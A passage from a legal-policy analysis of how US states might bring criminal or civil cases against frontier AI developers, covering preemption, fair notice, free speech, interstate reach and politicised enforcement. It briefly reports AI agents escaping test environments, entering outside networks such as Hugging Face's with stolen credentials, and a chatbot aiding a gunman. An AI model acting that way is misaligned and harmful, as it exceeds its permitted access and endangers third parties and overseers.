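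Civil suits are also cheaper for the state. A state attorney general can hire private lawyers who are paid a share of the winnings and nothing if they lose, so private investors may fund the case. The firms that represented Texas against the tobacco companies received $3.3 billion. In the lead paint litigation, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that cities and counties could use such lawyers in a nuisance suit as long as government lawyers stayed in control. Criminal cases can't be funded this way because a prosecutor must not have a financial stake in a conviction, so the public has to pay for them in advance.

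Settlement money can also distort a prosecutor's judgment. Ravitch acknowledged that some people would say PG&E had "bought its way out of a criminal prosecution". She replied that she had done the best she could with limited tools, and the figures support her. Sonoma received a monitor and money for wildfire victims, neither of which a fine would have provided. But no jury decided whether the company had committed a crime, and a developer with billions of dollars could make the same bargain repeatedly.

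### Agreements instead of trials

Federal prosecutors often use a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge but suspend it, usually for about three years, while the company pays a penalty and improves its conduct. They drop the charge if the company complies. In a non-prosecution agreement, they do not file the charge. Both became more common after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, following its conviction for obstructing an investigation of Enron. The firm employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with the crime, and the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

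Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, examined 306 such agreements with companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in only 104 of these cases, or 34%. They charged 414 people in total, most of whom were not senior executives. Ordinary convictions of companies have become rarer. Federal courts sentenced about 300 companies and other organisations in 2000 but only about 90 in 2021.

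Boeing's case shows how much a company can gain from such agreements. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, prosecutors charged the company, alleging that its pilots had misled regulators about the plane. In 2021 they deferred the charge in return for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2024, after a panel blew off one of Boeing's planes in flight, prosecutors decided that the company had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. Prosecutors then made a non-prosecution agreement with the company, and the judge reluctantly dismissed the case in November 2025. A jury had acquitted the only person charged, a former Boeing pilot, in 2022.

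Federal prosecutors would have similar reasons to spare a frontier developer. A convicted developer could lose government contracts, and government agencies and many businesses now depend on its models. An agreement could also require outside inspections sooner than a trial could. But supervision by a court or prosecutor does not guarantee that a company will become safe. Purdue committed more crimes after its first guilty plea, and PG&E's lines started the Camp Fire while the company was on probation.

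### Who would act first against an AI developer?

The shooting case gives a prosecutor the strongest reasons to act, because people are dead and the killer's messages are easy for a jury to understand. Florida's attorney general opened his criminal investigation before he filed his civil suit, the ABA Journal reports. The civil suit has moved ahead while the investigation has produced no charges, much as in the tobacco case. The two can also interfere with each other. For example, an executive who fears prosecution can refuse to testify in the civil suit, although the civil jury may hold his silence against him.

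The local prosecutor who is trying the gunman has another reason not to charge the company. If she told one jury that a chatbot had encouraged the killings, the gunman's lawyers could repeat her argument to the jury that decides his sentence. She would probably charge the company only if its staff had known about this particular user and kept serving him. Otherwise, the state attorney general would most likely sue under consumer protection law or leave the matter to the victims' families.

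Hugging Face, the obvious complainant in the breach case, chose to work with OpenAI, which left the state attorneys general to act. Slabe notes that fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from the company, and that Alabama served a subpoena under its consumer protection laws on August 24. California filed its nuisance suit in November. A criminal nuisance charge there would carry a fine of at most $1,000, while the civil suit could bring large penalties and an order to change the tests. There is also no injured person to put in front of a jury, so almost any prosecutor would choose the civil suit. It could plausibly end in a settlement like PG&E's, with money for the state and an independent monitor for the test environment, which would spare both sides a ruling on whether unsafe testing violates a public right.

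The training case would probably reach a prosecutor only if an employee reported it, because there has been no disaster, no family is asking for justice, and no inspector visits regularly. A state attorney general would again be the first to act, and could ask for an injunction without proving that anyone at the company was reckless, as Florida has done. A criminal charge would become much more likely if the company lied, because prosecutors know how to prove a false statement and jurors can understand one without deciding how dangerous AI is. The Pymms hid a basement, Purdue misled regulators about its drugs, and the most serious stage of the tobacco inquiry concerned what Brown & Williamson had told the Food and Drug Administration.

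## Legal limits and the risk of political enforcement

A developer has several defences that do not depend on whether its models are dangerous. It can argue that it had no warning its conduct was illegal, that the case punishes speech, that federal law takes priority, or that one state is trying to regulate conduct in other states. It can also object that an official brought the case for political reasons.

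### Fair notice

The US Constitution does not let a state convict anyone under a law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The Supreme Court has approved "substantial risk" as a standard for judging real conduct. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury". That law required judges to ask how risky a type of crime usually was and ignore what the defendant had done. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and noted that dozens of laws do so.

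That makes a general challenge to endangerment statutes hopeless. A developer could still argue that the training case resembles *Johnson*, because a jury judging an unfinished model would have to imagine what it might become.

A related rule stops judges from creating new crimes by reading old statutes in surprising ways. In 1960 two Black students sat down at a drugstore lunch counter in Columbia, South Carolina, and stayed after the manager asked them to leave. State law made it a crime to enter premises after being warned not to, but no one had warned the students before they came in. The state's highest court upheld their trespass convictions by reading the law to cover people who refuse to leave. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the US Supreme Court reversed the convictions because nobody could have expected that reading.

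The California Supreme Court took the same view in *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970). A man had attacked his pregnant former wife and killed the fetus, and prosecutors charged him with murder. The court held that the murder statute did not cover a fetus and that judges could not extend it, however shocking the attack. The legislature changed the law within months. A California judge who is alarmed by AI might likewise leave the matter to the legislature.

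Prosecutors can rely on *United States v. Lanier* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that fair warning does not require an earlier case with the same facts. The *Model Penal Code* covers endangerment by any means, so endangering people in a new way is not a new crime. For example, people can know that dropping bricks on a crowd from a drone is illegal without a statute specific to drones. The recklessness requirement also helps prosecutors answer a fair-warning objection, because a developer who did not know about the danger is not guilty.

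But someone can know that an activity is risky without knowing that the risk is legally unjustifiable, especially when the government encourages the activity. The White House's 2025 executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* treats American leadership in AI as a source of national security and "dominance across many domains". A developer charged merely for training a powerful model could fairly say that its government had urged it to, but it could not say the same about running a hacking test behind a faulty barrier, because no official encouraged that.

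Fair notice is a weaker defence in a civil suit. Courts tolerate vaguer laws when the penalty is civil, and a company that receives an injunction knows from then on what it must do.

### Speech

In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects it. One victim's widow has replied that free speech cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida was not prepared to treat it as speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

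If the output is speech, courts will probably compare the chatbot to a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, partly because the ideas in a book are not a product. OpenAI is making a similar argument in the Florida State University suits, where, according to Law360, it denies that ChatGPT is a product. That argument could weaken its defense against Florida's nuisance claim. The best objection to the claim is that harm from products belongs to product liability law, and OpenAI can hardly raise it while denying that ChatGPT is a product.

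The victims' lawyers would cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A hired killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man* when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. A federal appeals court let the families sue the publisher, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession. So in the shooting case the First Amendment adds little to the rules on complicity, which already require an intention to help. It matters more to a recklessness charge or a nuisance claim, because a court might refuse to let a state punish a company for giving factual answers when nobody there knew they were going to a killer.

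Florida's request that ChatGPT stop using first-person language is also open to challenge, because it would restrict how the company's chatbot expresses itself. The state has a much stronger case against false statements about ChatGPT's safety, because companies have no constitutional right to mislead their customers.

These arguments hardly matter in the breach case. An agent that enters a network with stolen credentials communicates with computers, but this is conduct, just as it is when a burglar types in an alarm code. Training a model on a large computer is probably conduct too, though publishing the finished weights is closer to speech. Courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, but they have allowed governments to regulate what it does.

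An order that forbids publication in advance needs an especially strong justification. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin granted one against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the government might lead to nuclear war, whereas wrongly ruling against the magazine would only limit its freedom for a time. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A judge might reason the same way about a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but the order could become pointless if a competitor published a similar model.

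### Section 230

Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, overrides conflicting state law, including criminal law, but doesn't affect federal criminal law. In 2016 a California judge used it to dismiss state pimping charges against the executives of Backpage, the prostitution-ad website that federal prosecutors later pursued.

Section 230 does not protect a company that helped create the content, even in part, and ChatGPT writes its own answers. During a 2023 hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text would probably fall outside Section 230. A developer could reply that the model only rearranges other people's writing, but so do most human writers. The developer's defense would be even weaker in the breach case, because the complaint is about what the agents did, not anything they published.

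### Federal law against state law

Almost all the charges and suits in question rest on state law, so preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the defence that could end the most cases at once. President Trump tried to move toward preemption by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025) describes the order's main measures: a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, limits on broadband grants to states whose laws the administration dislikes, and preparations for a national policy.

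But a president cannot repeal state law by executive order. The task force can sue a state, but it must persuade a judge that a federal statute or the Constitution forbids what the state is doing. The order also targets laws about AI, whereas reckless endangerment and public nuisance laws are much older and apply to everyone.

Congress can displace those older laws, but the version of preemption that came closest to passing in 2025 would have left them in force. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would have blocked only state AI laws that are not generally applicable. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

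In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and created federal requirements for frontier models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

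The sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption when they introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases reports that the preemption covers only the catastrophic risks that the new federal rules would address. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. In September, however, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that Congress was making no progress and that some House Democrats were asking the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards.

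The compromise in the FRONTIER Act would affect the three test cases differently. A state could still sue over a chatbot that helped a gunman or misled its users. But the training case is entirely about catastrophic risk, so it is the one a state would be most likely to lose. The outcome of the breach case would depend on whether the state described the break-in as a broken promise to customers or as a warning of something worse.

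A federal AI statute might override general state laws even if it did not mention them. A 1969 federal statute barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" about smoking and health on cigarette advertising. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the statute barred some ordinary injury claims, because a jury that awards damages for a missing warning in effect requires the warning. It did not bar claims of deliberate fraud. A developer would make the same argument about any federal AI statute with similar wording.

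OpenAI has already tried one preemption argument in Florida's suit. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reports that the company moved the case to federal court. Florida sued under state law, but one of its consumer protection claims relied on a violation of the federal law on children's online privacy. OpenAI could keep the case in federal court if that was enough to raise a federal question, or if "complete preemption" applied. That rare doctrine applies when Congress has taken over a subject so thoroughly that a state-law claim counts as federal from the start.

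The court rejected both arguments in September and returned the case to Highlands County, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling decided only which court should hear the suit, so OpenAI can still argue there that federal law overrides a particular claim. But that argument has little legal support because there is no federal statute on frontier AI.

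### One state's order, another state's computers

In the June complaint, the Florida Attorney General asked for an order against OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida". The September motion to stop the company from developing new models is not limited to the state. OpenAI could block teenagers in Florida from ChatGPT without blocking those in Georgia, but if it stopped developing a model, nobody in any state could use it.

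States may pass laws that have large effects elsewhere. California forbids the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the affected farms are in other states. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), but the law regulated sales within California. A Florida rule against selling an unsafe model to Floridians would be similar, while a Florida order to stop building the model in California or Texas would be like California forbidding Iowa farmers to keep pigs. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court held that Alabama could not use punitive damages to punish a company for sales in other states that were lawful there.

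Florida would answer that it is protecting itself from a danger that crosses its border, like the Tennessee fumes that killed forests in Georgia. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), in which Vermonters living on Lake Champlain had sued a New York paper mill for polluting the lake. The Court held that the federal Clean Water Act barred them from using Vermont's nuisance law but let them use New York's. Otherwise, a factory might have to meet the different standards of every state downstream.

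That decision interprets a statute about water, so it does not bind a court in an AI case. But its reasoning applies strongly to AI, because a developer's conduct can affect every state. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's testing threatens "any computer or network connected to the internet", and if that is true, all fifty states have the same complaint. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. Judges might define "aligned" differently, and OpenAI would have to satisfy the strictest definition. California has the best claim to set a single standard because OpenAI is based there.

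Criminal charges face a similar limit. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court let Michigan punish a man for a fraud he had mostly arranged from Illinois, because he intended it to do harm in Michigan and it did. A reckless developer intends no harm, and in the training case it has not yet done any. Many modern statutes also let a state prosecute when a result of the crime occurs there. A Pennsylvania prosecutor could argue that danger to Pennsylvanians is such a result. By the same reasoning, though, every state with an endangerment law could prosecute every training run.

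### The politicisation argument

Some of these problems come from the breadth of the old laws, and so does the fear that officials will use them for political ends. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Endangerment and nuisance laws are so broad that officials have a lot of freedom in deciding when to use them.
2. Most of these officials are elected, so they need votes and donations.
3. Several developers do similar things, so an official can choose which one to pursue.
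4. An official can therefore choose for political reasons, and a court will find this hard to detect.

In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague a California law that required people to give the police "credible and reliable" identification when stopped. Edward Lawson, a Black man who liked to walk around San Diego, had been stopped under it about fifteen times. The Court said that preventing arbitrary enforcement is an even more important reason to forbid vague laws than giving people notice of what is illegal.

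The second step also holds for the two officials who have gone furthest against OpenAI. Governor Ron DeSantis appointed James Uthmeier attorney general of Florida in 2025, and the next election for the office was in November 2026. Between April and September of that year, Uthmeier announced his criminal investigation, civil suit, proposed law and motion to halt new models. He promoted the motion with a video on X, in which he told OpenAI to "stop selling it to kids" and invited Altman to join the state's request if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down (Stan). Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued thirteen days after California's election. But neither man chose when the university shooting or the Hugging Face breach would happen, so the timing proves little.

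Suing an AI company seems to help a Florida Republican politically, even though Trump wants states to regulate AI less. On the day Uthmeier sued, Byron Donalds, Trump's choice for governor, said states "need to lead" on AI rules, Latin Times reports.

AI companies and their executives also spend money on elections, which gives officials reasons to help or hurt them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. If attorneys general punished the other party's donors, Republican attorneys general would have spared OpenAI and gone after Anthropic.

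### Has OpenAI been singled out?

OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out depends on how similar the developers are, as does the third step of the argument. In August 2026, Meta announced that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company. According to SHOOTonline, Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, a firm it had hired to run cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had also described models that got around other companies' security. No state is known to have filed a nuisance suit over either company's incidents.

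There are reasons other than politics for singling out OpenAI. Hundreds of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, it had missed earlier warnings, and it has admitted more than 80 losses of control. A police officer who stops the fastest of several speeding cars has a good reason for the choice. But California would find its choice harder to defend if another company turned out to have a similar record and the state did nothing.

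Bonta does not seem to have started out hostile to OpenAI. In September 2025 he said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman and by what the company was doing about harm to children (Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). A month later he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, in return for safety commitments. States have also sued other AI companies. The first state suit over an AI chatbot was Kentucky's case against Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

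The table shows the parties of the attorneys general who have acted against OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Action against OpenAI | Party |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida sues over ChatGPT | Republican |
| June 12 | New York serves a subpoena for 42 states | Both |
| October 14 | Eight states sue over ChatGPT | Seven Republicans, one Democrat |
| November 16 | California sues over testing | Democrat |

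New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is a Democrat, but the coalition described in Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) is so large that it must include both parties. In another sign of bipartisanship, Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition that demanded answers about the Hugging Face breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), however, describes the October suits as having "a notable partisan cast", since Arizona's attorney general is the only Democrat among the eight.

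Of the ten states that have sued, two have Democratic attorneys general and eight have Republican ones, who are defying a Republican president who wants the states to do less. This is good evidence that the suits are not a partisan attack on OpenAI. They could still have another political motive, because a famous and unpopular company is a tempting target for both parties.

Other officials have put openly political pressure on AI companies. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta under the state's consumer protection law. He objected that their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on opposing antisemitism. He was challenging an opinion with the same kind of power that other attorneys general use against unsafe products.

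In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Defense Department labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism, although an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. Neither measure relied on endangerment or nuisance law, but an administration or state willing to punish a developer in this way might well also use a criminal statute that covers almost any serious risk.

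### The same complaint about climate suits

Oil companies have argued for a decade that enforcement against them is politically motivated. In 2016 Exxon Mobil sued the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts, who were investigating whether it had misled investors and consumers about climate change. Exxon claimed that the officials wanted to silence it and had coordinated with activists. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2018 because she found it implausible that they were investigating in bad faith. New York then took its fraud case to trial and lost in 2019 because it had not proved that Exxon misled investors.

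Exxon therefore failed to stop a case it called political, but won it on the evidence. It also paid for years of investigation and a trial, which is much of the harm that the politicisation argument predicts. The states' climate suits have come almost entirely from Democratic attorneys general. The Trump administration responded in 2025 by suing Hawaii and Michigan to stop them from taking oil companies to court. If one party came to support AI developers and the other to oppose them, AI suits could become partisan in the same way.

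### Selective and vindictive prosecution

A company claiming selective prosecution must show that similar offenders were not prosecuted and that the prosecutor chose it because of something like race, religion or the exercise of a constitutional right. The leading case, *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), shows how hard this is. Black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles asked to see the prosecutors' records. Their evidence was that the defendant was Black in all 24 crack cases the local federal defender's office closed in 1991. The Supreme Court refused their request because they had not identified any white dealers whom the prosecutors could have charged in federal court and did not.

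OpenAI could at least name Meta and Anthropic as comparable companies. The state would reply that their incidents were smaller, and OpenAI would then need evidence of motive, most of which is in the state's files. Under *Armstrong*, a defendant cannot get access to those files without already having some evidence. The state may also legally choose a company because it is large or well known.

The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in Wayte v. United States is even less helpful to developers. In the early 1980s, the government prosecuted young men for failing to register for the draft only if they had reported themselves or someone else had reported them. David Wayte had written to officials to say that he would not register. The Court upheld the policy, although it meant that the government mostly prosecuted people who spoke out. By the same logic, a state may sue developers that publish reports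 on their escaped agents and leave alone those that keep quiet.

Vindictive prosecution means punishing someone for using a legal right. In *Blackledge v. Perry* (1974), a North Carolina prisoner was convicted of a misdemeanor over a fight. When he asked for the new trial that state law allowed him, the prosecutor charged him with a felony for the same fight. The Supreme Court forbade the felony charge. But in 1982 the Court refused to presume bad motives when a prosecutor adds charges before trial. OpenAI could complain that Bonta sued after it resisted his subpoenas, but officials often sue companies that do not answer their questions.

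A company can also sue the official for retaliating against its speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because she disliked its support for guns. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their power over one business to punish another's speech. But in 2025 an appeals court threw out the claim for damages against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. That same year, Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, won an appeals court ruling that blocked an investigation Texas's attorney general had opened after the group published critical reporting about X.

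Retaliation claims usually fail if the official had a reasonable case. William Moore, whose company made mail-scanning machines, lobbied against the Postal Service's plans, and federal prosecutors later charged him. After a judge acquitted him for lack of evidence, he sued the postal inspectors, but the Supreme Court held in *Hartman v. Moore* (2006) that he had to prove there had been no probable cause for the charges. Probable cause is easier to show for broader offences, so retaliation claims offer the least protection under laws like reckless endangerment, where it is most needed.

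### Grand juries and judges

A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide whether the prosecution has enough evidence to bring a charge. Grand juries normally hear only the prosecutor's side and rarely refuse to indict. In 2010 federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries turned down 11. But they may still block a case that looks political. After Trump publicly called for the prosecution of Letitia James, who had sued him for fraud, a grand jury indicted her in October 2025. A judge dismissed the case because the prosecutor had been unlawfully appointed, and two more grand juries then refused to indict her.

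A developer would often not have the protection of a grand jury. Many states let prosecutors bring charges without a grand jury, particularly for misdemeanors, and reckless endangerment is usually a misdemeanor. States are more likely to bring civil suits, which do not involve grand juries.

The remaining safeguard is the judge, who can dismiss a case that has no legal basis and must approve any injunction. Judges who hear these cases in Florida and California also face elections, though nonpartisan ones. They are still a better safeguard than the doctrines on motive, because they can reject a weak case without deciding why the official brought it.

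### Doing nothing is also a choice

Supporters of enforcement can reply that an attorney general who ignores a dangerous test makes a political choice too. Companies lobby and donate to be left alone, and the president's order against state AI laws is as political as any lawsuit. If officials had to avoid every case that might win them votes, they could not prosecute polluters or corrupt landlords either.

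This reply is right about the choice but overlooks how differently the options affect competition. A state that does nothing treats all developers alike. If a judge stops only OpenAI from building new models, its competitors gain an enormous advantage, and whoever chose the defendant has in effect decided which companies benefit. An order to repair a leaky test environment distorts competition much less, and the state could reasonably demand the same of every developer. Political influence over the choice of defendant therefore matters less the narrower the remedy is.

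An attorney general could also announce in advance which conduct will lead to a suit. For example, Bonta could say that he will sue any developer whose agents break into an outside system after an earlier escape. The public could then see whether he applied the rule to a company he liked.

### Enforcement under a safety statute

Legislatures can write such rules into law. The main American example is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report certain serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum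 notes that Illinois's legislature has passed its own frontier safety bill.

A statute like this largely solves the problem of fair notice and makes favouritism easier to spot. Suppose agents escape from three companies, which report the incidents after 10, 20 and 25 days. Two have clearly missed the deadline, and an attorney general who sued only one of them would have to explain why. Under nuisance law, he could call one company's conduct unreasonable and another's acceptable, and nobody could cite a fixed deadline to prove him wrong.

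But the attorney general still decides whom to sue, and a specific statute covers only what its drafters anticipated. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which sounds like a violation of SB 53, but the caption of his complaint cites only the nuisance and unfair competition laws. SB 53 may not cover the Hugging Face breach, because most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Its penalties are also small for companies of this size.

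SB 53 does even less in the training case. It requires a developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, but sets no limit on how large a risk the developer may take. An attorney general who wanted to stop a training run, rather than just penalise a late report, would still have to use the older, broader laws.
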